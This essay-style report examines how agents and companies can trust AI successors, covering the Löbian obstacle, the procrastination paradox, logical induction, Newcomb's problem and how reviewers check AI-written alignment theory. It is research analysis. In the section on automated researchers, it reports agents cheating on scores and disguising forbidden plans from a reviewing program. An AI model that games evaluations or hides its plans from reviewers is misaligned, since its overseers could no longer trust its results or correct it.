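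In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) connect the paradox with the Löbian obstacle. They describe an agent that takes a fallback action, here pressing the button, unless it can prove that another action is at least as good. If the agent reasons in ZFC, it can't prove that its future self is trustworthy, so it can't justify leaving the button and it presses it. The obstacle that hinders the agent when it wants to build a successor therefore also makes it press the button. A good definition of trust has to allow sensible handovers without allowing endless delay.

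A commenter under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and infinite situations seem unlikely. With only a hundred agents, the last one has nobody to rely on and presses the button, so the other ninety-nine were right to leave it. The commenter also gives the best reply, which is that a person sees immediately that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so the definition has not captured how people reason about trust. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever the details of the agent. An agent with no deadline for a task, such as replacing a worn valve on the tank, could fall into the paradox.

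### Replacing proof with probability

Another proposal gave the agent degrees of belief instead of proofs. It started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would satisfy True("φ") ↔ φ for every sentence φ, so the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", would produce a contradiction.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Their reflection principle runs, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

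If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own values at any finite precision, but never to exact ones. A probabilistic liar, a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", shows why this helps.

- If P(G) were 0.3, P would be certain that its value lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.8, P would be certain that its value lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
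- If P(G) is 0.5, P is certain that its value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower interval around 0.5. It never learns on which side of 0.5 the value falls, so nothing forces the value to change.

The inequalities have to be strict. A comment under *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes the principle with ≤ in the first condition. If P(G), a and b are all 0.5, that version makes P assign probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is both above and below 0.5.

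The four proved that there is a coherent P with this property, one that also obeys the ordinary rules of probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. An announcement from MIRI (2013) suggested that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, but said nobody had explored this yet.

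The hope was that an agent with such a P could rely on its own later judgement, but this agent also fails in the button example. Fallenstein and Soares, citing a note Fallenstein wrote in 2014, report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form" as systems based on proof.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simple version for a related idea, the reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely programs are to give certain outputs, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. Let pₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Agent n must press it if pₙ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything if pₙ₊₁ is 1. If pₙ were below 1, pₙ₊₁ would be too, since it can't be larger than pₙ. Agent n would then have to press the button, which would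 make pₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every pₙ is therefore 1, so no agent has to press, and the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to somebody pressing the button even if nobody ever does.

The reflection principle is also limited because it describes P from the outside, while an agent that relies on its future self needs to believe the principle as well as obey it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P can assign probability 1 to its own coherence, but can't assign any positive probability to being coherent and also satisfying a version of the principle stated in its own language. A weaker internal version, which allows a small error in the interval and in the certainty, does follow from the original principle. So the original theorem gives an agent accurate beliefs about its probabilities, but the agent can't fully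 know that they are accurate.

### Trusting only that the next system is consistent

A repair came out of the same December 2013 workshop as the note on the button. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) weakens the requirement on each system, so that Tₙ has to prove only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, not that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

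Write ψ(n) for "n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with one added axiom:

ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and Peano arithmetic can confirm it for any particular n by checking that one number. So each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The clause looks like a pointless complication, but without it T₀ would prove a contradiction, by an argument like the proof of Löb's theorem. Fallenstein shows as follows that the systems with the clause are consistent:

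1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, Peano arithmetic can confirm this, and the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing. Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic.
2. Tₙ₋₁ is then Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that system, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all the systems in this finite tower are consistent.
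3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. This is the same as proving that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction, so by step 3 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.
5. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent. The other systems are too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would be able to prove that it is, as well as that it isn't.

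Every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every added axiom is true, which makes the systems sound as well. The earlier sequence fails at this last step. If the axiom of Tₙ were that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, rather than consistent, the five steps would still work, but consistency would no longer make the axioms true.

Every system in that altered sequence would prove that ZFC is inconsistent. Let S be "ZFC is inconsistent" and let X be "every system in the sequence proves S". Suppose Peano arithmetic proves X. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves S, and since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it proves S too. (If ψ(n) were false, Tₙ would not trust Tₙ₊₁, but then S would be true and even Peano arithmetic could prove it.) This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. An agent in the unsound sequence would therefore be wrong about set theory as well as about buttons.

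Trust in consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the tank never overflows, but the tank overflowed at step 5,000. If a computer can simulate the tank, Peano arithmetic can confirm the overflow by working through the 5,000 steps, so Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that the tank overflows and be inconsistent. An agent that knows Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore believe its "never" proofs. The reasoning doesn't work for "eventually" goals. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that somebody presses the button and nobody did, no finite amount of checking would produce a contradiction. Agents that trust only consistency therefore can't use line 4 of the paradox, and they press the button.

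Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that sum discounted rewards over time, because a comparison between two such sums can also take the "never" form. Fallenstein also proposed rescuing reflective oracles by assuming that sufficiently late actions matter very little. Either approach gives an agent a reason to press the button now.

### Cases that came later

Fallenstein's sequence deals with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. So does model polymorphism, a method under which an agent trusts a successor on only some of its goals. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a summer workshop at MIRI, says this success made it harder to see what was still wrong. People were dissatisfied with the solutions but had not said clearly why, so the workshop participants looked for new cases.

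In one of these, an agent runs out of memory and writes a difficult theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the note. It knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it concludes that the theorem has a proof in its own system. Löb's theorem implies that it can't in general infer the theorem from this, so it can't use its notes. Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "φ is provable", or "it is provable that φ is provable", as if it were φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the original Löbian obstacle.

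Another test case is an agent that examines its own code. Many agents with strict safety requirements would choose to shut themselves down, because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. An agent in Fallenstein's sequence could avoid this only by rewriting itself every time it examined its code, since an agent using Tₙ can trust one using Tₙ₊₁ but not one using Tₙ. Model polymorphism passes this test, but Yudkowsky argued that it does so on a technicality, because the agent trusts its future self only for being in the future.

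The test cases can themselves be wrong. In a third case, an agent faces a hard calculation and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take some action. It seems the agent should be able to save time by doing the same. A commenter objected that an agent built to pass this test would be easy to manipulate. Someone who predicts its behaviour perfectly could tell it that it is about to take an action, and it would conclude that the action is safe and take it, whatever the action was. In the current version of the post, the copy must have worked out the decision itself. Someone who tested a definition against the original case would have rejected a good definition because it describes an agent that resists this manipulation.

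### Logical induction's trust in its future beliefs

Logical induction, the 2016 algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were market prices, has a weaker form of self-trust. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day, chosen by some rule that depends on n. Let E be the algorithm's expected value on day n. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let I be 1 if Pₘ(φ) is above some threshold p and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows:

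E(φ × I) ≥ p × E(I).

If E(I) is not close to zero, dividing by it shows that the algorithm, told only that it will later believe φ with a probability above 90%, would now believe φ with a probability of at least about 90%. In the exact theorem, I rises gradually from 0 to 1 near the threshold, which avoids trouble with sentences like G. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the algorithm never claims that a later belief must be true.

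No later case has refuted the theorem, but it describes only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor still satisfies the definition after any change to its prices on finitely many days. If someone replaced its first million days of beliefs with near-certainty that opening the inlet fully is safe, every theorem about logical inductors would still hold for it, including the one about self-trust. The definition therefore gives a company no assurance about a decision on a particular day. A specific algorithm might behave well much sooner, but people would need a different theorem to know that.

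The theorem also covers only beliefs, not how an agent should act on them. This matters because the fault in probabilistic reflection appeared only after people combined its beliefs with a rule for pressing a button.

### Tiling with expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever they expect to lead to the best outcome, instead of acting on proof, and ask when such an agent would not want to modify itself. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent that reasons this way trusts itself.

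They work with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every situation it might meet. The theorem is that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof takes a few lines:

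1. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is a policy without it that produces the same outward behaviour.
2. By assumption, the world rewards only outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good.
3. So no policy with self-modification is better than every policy without it.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying" because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later calculation. The theorem meets its own definition of trust but not the Vingean principle, which forbids the parent to work out the successor's choices in advance. The theorem also shows only that the agent has no reason to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

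Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but in 2010 Dai found a case it gets wrong. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing it is the second time. It receives $10 if both choices are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks the other choice is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green. So it chooses red whenever q is above two thirds, although two greens would pay twice as much as two reds.

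To prove that this agent doesn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces such coordination problems. They then criticise their own theorem because the agent's trust in itself comes almost entirely from a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that it considers its own decisions good, not from how it makes them. A third attempt replaces this with narrower assumptions, including one about how well the agent expects its own later choices to turn out. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes that assumption further. It shows that an error in the agent's knowledge of its later choice carries over to the final result without growing, but the error has to shrink to zero for all self-modifications at once as the agent learns. The theorem doesn't show whether a real agent learns to predict itself that well.

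### How people found the faults

The fault in the 2013 sequence came to light through a concrete case involving an endless line of agents, a button and no deadline. The proof was correct, and nobody found the fault by rereading it. The cases of the notebook and the two coloured buttons revealed faults in other theories in the same way. Each time, somebody described one situation and worked out what an agent that satisfied the definition would do. The exceptions are the result about P's beliefs about itself and the weakness in logical induction, which researchers found by proving further theorems.

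This took between a few months and about a year. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work on tiling agents at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The note on the paradox followed in December 2013, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) traces several of that month's results to workshops in July and November. Probabilistic reflection became public in March 2013, and Fallenstein's note on its failure is from 2014. Dai took about a year to find the flaw in his own theory.

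Most of the people who found the faults had built the theories themselves or were close colleagues of those who had. Herreshoff contributed both to the sequence and to the theorem against it. They could also draw on earlier failed attempts. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's account of how the reflection principle came about, describes how Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the group refuted one version after another until one survived. A company that received the principle from an AI system would see only the surviving version.

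An outside reader would have had some advantages. The button argument is six lines long and needs no advanced mathematics. A logician who knew that theories can't keep proving each other 2-consistent forever would have suspected the 2013 sequence at once. Outsiders did find errors. For example, in an online discussion of the workshop's results, a reader pointed out that the proof of the procrastination theorem assumes that arithmetic can define the sequence of systems, which Yudkowsky's note had not stated, and the point was conceded. But this error was a gap in the theorem's statement, which a proof assistant would also have exposed, and it did not concern the definition of trust.

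The 2013 sequence would probably have got past a reviewer who tested it only on safety goals. A consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic proves no false claims of the form "this never happens", so every proof in the sequence that the tank never overflows is correct. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to try a goal that an agent can put off, which is not an obvious test for a theory about preventing disasters. Even someone who had read about the paradox could miss the point. A commenter under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* wrote, after going back to the papers, that the missing ingredient had been the distinction between consistency and soundness, which the commenter did not often think about.

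A reader who already knows the button, notebook and coloured-button cases can test a new definition against each of them in an afternoon. An AI system that knows the literature will have done the same, so its theory will probably pass them all. Exposing any remaining fault would require a case that nobody has thought of yet. In the past, finding such a case took months of work by people who knew the theory in depth, and the company's reviewers would have to acquire that knowledge first.

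## Judging claims that no proof settles

People can reject a definition of trust once somebody finds a counterexample like the endless line of agents and the button. Even if the definition in the paper on trusting successors passes every known case, and the company's reviewers find no new counterexample after months of searching, two of the paper's claims still have no proof. The first is that agents ought to reason in the way the definition requires. The second is that the theorem is informative about the company's own model, which is a trained neural network and not an agent that acts on proofs.

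### How people check different kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and people only have to look at the number. In what he calls normal science, people check ideas by experiment or by formal methods like those mathematicians use. In conceptual research, neither is available, so people think, argue and come to a view, but never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the far future and some political debates.

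Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on how people can check the result, not the kind of thinking that produced it. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test it with experiments and mathematics. A question can also change category. Whether AI systems might deceive their trainers was purely theoretical until people had systems capable enough to experiment on.

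Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating experimental and formal alignment research, and thinks people should use the results to help automate the rest. People have a good record of judging such work. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and mostly agree about it, whereas disagreements in philosophy tend to last. Companies also have commercial reasons to work out how to judge AI-written biology, and their methods may carry over to alignment.

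His other reason is that reliable AI experimenters could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, they could train a model on questions that are easy to judge and see whether it stays reliable on harder questions that people can still judge. The result would be evidence of how the model behaves on questions that people can't judge. Carlsmith sees nothing circular in this, since people could build an AI system that does physics without first doing a lot of physics themselves. He admits that building a trustworthy AI researcher might still need conceptual advances that people have to make on their own.

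A theory of reflective reasoning is partly formal and partly conceptual. Carlsmith counts both attempts to formalise agency and the 2016 paper on logical induction as conceptual research, even though the paper consists largely of theorems. This seems right, because the proofs show what a logical inductor does but not that a good reasoner should be one.

Under Carlsmith's plan, much of the theory would come late. But experimental work on AI already includes training successors, so a company that follows his plan has to decide which successors to trust while it waits for the theory.

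### Research with a measurable target

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI systems can already do a good deal of alignment research when people can measure success. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

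The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.32 on another scores 0.4, the square root of 0.5 × 0.32. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. Methods were also rejected if they made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

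For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

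People had to build the benchmarks before the agents could work. When the agents used only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these methods became a reported result.

An AI system searching for a theory of reflective reasoning could aim only at the known test cases, such as the button and the notebook. If it revised its theory until the theory passed them all, people would learn little about how the theory would do on the next case, just as success on a single benchmark did not carry over. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people can measure, and they list new failures, which have no benchmark, as an open problem.

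They also ran a small experiment close to the situation the theory describes. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% in an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Here a weaker model improved a stronger one, and people judged the result by testing the stronger model. The audit is good evidence about those ten failures in conversations like the simulated ones. A theory of trusting successors would have to justify trust in situations that nobody has tested.

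### Newcomb's problem

No benchmark can settle which principles an agent ought to reason by, so people have to rely on judgement. Specialists who have thought about the same case for decades can still disagree. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, is the best-known example.

A player sees two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000. An opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor guessed what the player would do. If it predicted that the player would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and otherwise it left the box empty. The player knows all this.

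Suppose the predictor is right with probability p. People who take only the opaque box then receive $1,000,000 × p on average, and people who take both receive $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Taking one box gives the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

The argument for taking both boxes is just as simple. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. Taking both gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the player who takes both is $1,000 better off either way.

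Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best outcome, which means taking both boxes. Two surveys show how professional philosophers divide on this choice.

| Group | Respondents counted | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
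| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The 2009 figures come from PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, and PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the 2020 figures for all philosophers. The rise between the two years is misleading because the 2009 figures count people who skipped the question, while the 2020 figures leave out 714 people who skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. With those people included, 19% chose one box in 2020 and 23% chose two. The surveys also covered different groups of departments. Philosophers were not close to a consensus in either year.

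Decision theorists agree with each other much more, so a reviewer might reasonably follow them. But they could agree because they understand the problem better, or because people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to enter the field. The commentary *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which is also the source of the decision theorists' figures, calls them "astonishingly wrong" on this question and tries to explain why other fields do better. If an AI system's theory implied that a good agent takes one box, most decision theorists would consider that a mistake, while this commentator would consider it a success.

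A theory of reflective reasoning can't easily avoid the question of whether a good agent should approve of successors that reason as it does. Suppose an agent follows causal decision theory and learns on Monday that a predictor will examine its program on Tuesday and put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. On Wednesday the agent can take just the closed box, or also take a second box that holds a thousand dollars. On Monday, changing its program would cause the million to appear, so the agent will want to replace itself with a successor that takes one box, which means it doesn't approve of successors that reason as it does. Someone who thinks a good agent should approve of them will count this as a refutation of causal decision theory. A defender can answer that the predictor rewards agents of a particular kind, and that this doesn't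 make those agents rational. If somebody paid people a million dollars to become irrational, it might be rational to accept, but those who accepted would still be irrational afterwards.

Both sides know what each theory recommends. They disagree about whether rationality requires agents to be stable under self-modification, and working through the example more carefully doesn't settle that.

### Whether people have a method for philosophy

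Wei Dai sees such disagreements as a sign that people do not understand philosophy itself well enough. A mathematician can settle a dispute with a proof, and a physicist can often settle one with an experiment. Philosophers have made progress, but nobody can state a procedure that guarantees more of it, or say what makes a philosophical argument correct. Dai calls the study of these questions metaphilosophy. His worry about AI runs roughly like this:

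1. To get an AI system to do philosophy well, people need some way of telling good philosophical answers from bad ones.
2. All they have is their own judgement, which they can't fully explain and which often conflicts with other people's.
3. If the system gives a new answer to a philosophical question, people can tell whether they find it convincing, but they have no separate way to tell whether it is right.

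According to *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, a summary of Dai's position, he fears a system that makes bad assumptions about ethics, infinity or decision theory but is competent enough in practical matters to cause a disaster. In an interview with Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Dai discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. He also discussed whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably fall dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

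One objection is that people often recognise good work without a theory of what makes it good. Children learn to spot ungrammatical sentences years before anyone teaches them grammar. Carlsmith points out that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions. Most philosophers also think their subject has made progress. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 42% said it had made a lot and 47% a little.

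Agreement about quality lets people identify careful, original work, but such work can still defend a false theory. Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem have produced plenty of it, and at most one side is right. Agreement about quality therefore gives limited help to a company that needs to know whether the theory is correct.

Some people suspect that there is no correct way of doing philosophy, just as there are no correct tastes. That would make Dai's problem different but no easier. If the right standard of self-trust is partly a matter of choice, a more capable system can't discover it. People would have to choose a standard and tell the system.

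People working on Dai's problem have also suggested ways to act without solving it, such as looking for safety schemes that don't depend on controversial philosophy, or checking that a scheme gives acceptable results under every position that people seriously hold. The company could take this approach with the rule for trusting successors. Causal and evidential decision theory agree about the tank controller, because nobody fills the tank based on a prediction of what the controller will do, so the rule would be safe to use there whichever theory is right.

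The two theories differ when someone can predict the agent or when the agent deals with copies of itself. People rarely face these situations, but they are ordinary for AI models, since anyone with a model's files can run it a thousand times and see what it does. A rule restricted to uncontroversial cases would therefore leave out many that a successor might meet.

### Relying on refutations

One might reply to Dai that people don't need a test for correct theories if they can check refutations. A counterexample shows that a theory is wrong, and others can confirm it quickly even if it took years to find. Reviewers could then ask many people and AI systems to try to refute the theory, and accept it if they all fail.

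The button case is the best evidence for this reply, because readers needed six lines to see what was wrong with a theory that had taken experts months to build. But those six lines show only that nobody presses the button. They refute the theory because everybody also agrees that this is a bad outcome for agents who want somebody to press it. Newcomb's problem has a derivation that is equally easy to check, but people disagree about which outcome is bad. A kernel or a careful reader can confirm what a theory implies, but this refutes the theory only when people share a judgement about the case.

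Carlsmith's remark about forceful objections suggests, probably correctly, that people agree on which objections are forceful more often than they agree on theories. Philosophers have abandoned many definitions because of a single counterexample each. The reply therefore works for part of the problem, and reviewers should collect as many refutations as they can, but they will still be left with theories that nobody has refuted.

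When reviewers find no serious flaw in a theory, how much that means depends on how likely their search was to find one, so they need to know that likelihood. Suppose they start out thinking that the theory has an even chance of containing a serious flaw. If their search would find such a flaw 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. If their search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

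Reviewers could estimate what share of errors they catch by planting some. Carlsmith suggests introducing mistakes into philosophical arguments to test whether people can learn to detect them with AI help. Reviewers could likewise introduce subtle faults into the definitions in sound papers about self-trust and count how many a search finds. This would be well worth doing, but it would probably overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. Whoever plants an error has to understand it first, so the test would include only kinds of error that people already know how to make. Nobody could have planted the procrastination paradox in early 2013, for example, because it was not yet a known kind of error.

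Refutations can also eliminate too much. Each major decision theory has cases in which many people think it gives the wrong answer. Löb's theorem shows that an agent can't use a consistent system, prove whatever its successor can prove, and fully trust those proofs all at once, though each requirement is attractive. This result is mathematically certain, but it leaves open which requirement people should give up. An AI system might make a good case for dropping one. To reject the proposal, reviewers would need to show that another choice is better. That means weighing the flaws of two imperfect theories, a kind of judgement that people had hoped refutations would let them avoid.

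### From an idealised agent to a trained network

Even if everyone agreed that the definition was right, the company would still have to decide whether the theorem applied to its model. A theorem of this kind is a claim about how every agent with certain properties behaves, so to apply it directly, the company has to show that the model has those properties. The tank controller acts only on proofs in T, but nobody wrote a list of axioms into the company's neural network, which can state a rule and break it a page later.

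A theorem about an ideal controller guarantees nothing about a network that only comes close to it, even though in engineering small departures from an idealised model usually cause small errors. Suppose the theorem covers controllers that never accept an invalid proof, but the real controller accepts one in every 100,000 decisions. The theorem then doesn't apply to it, and at one decision per second it will accept an invalid proof about once every 28 hours. The company would need a different theorem that bounds how much harm a given rate of error can do.

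Errors can also do less harm than the theory implies. An inconsistent formal system proves that every action is safe, but people and language models often hold contradictory beliefs without drawing that conclusion. So we may learn as little about a network from an idealised agent's failure as from its success.

There is some reason to think that idealised agents are a guide to future AI systems. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money to anyone who offers it the right series of trades, so one might expect training to remove inconsistencies as systems become more capable. But training removes only the inconsistencies that hurt a system's performance during training. Inconsistent beliefs about what a more capable successor will do might not hurt its performance until it builds one.

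Critics of agent foundations complain that the field has studied extremely intelligent idealised agents for years without producing testable predictions about real systems. Researchers in the field respond by citing Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. If language models roughly approximate it, they should predict the output of random programs reasonably well without special training, and apparently they do. These researchers admit that the connection is loose. The result is also about prediction, so it doesn't show that networks trust their successors in the way that any theory describes.

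Testable predictions would move part of the question into what Carlsmith calls normal science. One such prediction comes from the theorem about a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs. Researchers could give a language model difficult mathematical questions, tell it only that its confidence in some answer will be above 90% after an hour of work, and check whether its confidence is already at least about 90%. If the model ignored its own later judgement, the theory would describe it poorly. If the prediction held, the company would have learned something about current models, but nothing direct about a successor that hasn't been built yet.

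Engineers could also build a system that fits the theorem instead of looking for the theorem inside a network. A neural network could propose actions along with proofs that they are safe, and a small conventional program would pass an action to the motors only after a kernel accepted its proof. That program would satisfy the definition exactly, so it wouldn't matter whether the network did. This is a sensible design for the water tank, provided the description of the pump is accurate and the network has no other way to affect the tank.

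The company's problem is harder because its model writes code and helps train other models. Nobody has formally defined a safe piece of research or a safe training run, so the model has no formal statement to prove. An engineer could define "safe" narrowly, for instance by forbidding a list of commands, but then a proof of safety would guarantee only that the model never uses those commands.

### Acting on a result that nobody understands

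After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed several independent proof-checking kernels, Daniel Litt considered it almost certainly correct but said that no human yet understood it. A company could likewise have a proof about successor systems that is almost certainly correct but that no one yet understands. Bowkis and colleagues warn that solutions for far more capable systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

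In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede, two philosophers who work on mathematics, think that such a result lacks something important. For most of history, they write, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and they could then share those ideas with other mathematicians. A proof therefore gave its readers a reason to believe the theorem that didn't depend on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians find and repair together over time. A formal proof has no gaps, and a machine can check it without anyone understanding it, but they suspect that the many AI-written formal proofs will make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

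Many mathematicians had expressed a similar concern before the Riemann proof existed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding. The working group recommends that mathematical organisations consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in results obtained with automated tools. It also warns that AI systems can produce plausible but wrong arguments, including in formalizations, where the difficulty is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

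The case for acting on a claim without understanding why it is true is that people often do so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Engineers use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a kernel on the Riemann proof, so belief in it doesn't depend on trusting whoever announced it. If the company understands the exact statement of the theorem about successors and agrees with its definitions, an opaque proof is no reason to doubt it. The Riemann hypothesis meets that standard because mathematicians have understood its statement since the nineteenth century, even though nobody understands the proof.

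Understanding a proof has another use, which matters a lot when the theorem describes an idealised agent and the company has a neural network. Someone who has followed Fallenstein's proof about trusting only consistency can see why it works for a goal like "the tank never overflows" and fails for a goal like "somebody eventually presses the button", and so can make a good guess about agents that the theorem doesn't quite cover. A person who knows only that a kernel accepted the proof can rely on the theorem exactly as stated, but doesn't know what happens when a hypothesis is slightly false.

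Reviewers could learn something about where a theorem holds without reading its proof. They could ask the AI system to prove the same conclusion from weaker hypotheses, or to show that a particular hypothesis is necessary by constructing an agent that satisfies the others but not the conclusion. Each answer would come with its own formal proof. After fifty such answers, reviewers would know a good deal about where the theorem holds. But they would have to think of the right questions, and finding good questions about self-trust has always been the slow part of this research.

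The consequences of a mistake matter too. If the Riemann proof turned out to be wrong, mathematicians would withdraw it and everything that depended on it. Dai has similarly argued that people may misjudge an AI system's economic advice, but a country can usually recover from a bad policy. A company that hands its research over to an untrustworthy successor might not be able to recover, so it has more reason than mathematicians do to insist on understanding before it acts.

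A written explanation is useful only if it matches what it explains. Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe every method in a short paper before testing it, and used a separate AI program to reject the method if the code differed materially from the description. For a formal proof, a company could require a stronger check by having the AI system divide its argument into perhaps a dozen main steps and state each as a separate lemma in Lean. The kernel would confirm that each lemma was true and that the theorem followed from them, so reviewers would only have to check that the lemmas matched the explanation. People could then follow the outline of the argument without taking any step on trust, though they might still not understand why an individual lemma was true if its proof ran to thousands of pages.

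## How a persuasive wrong answer comes about

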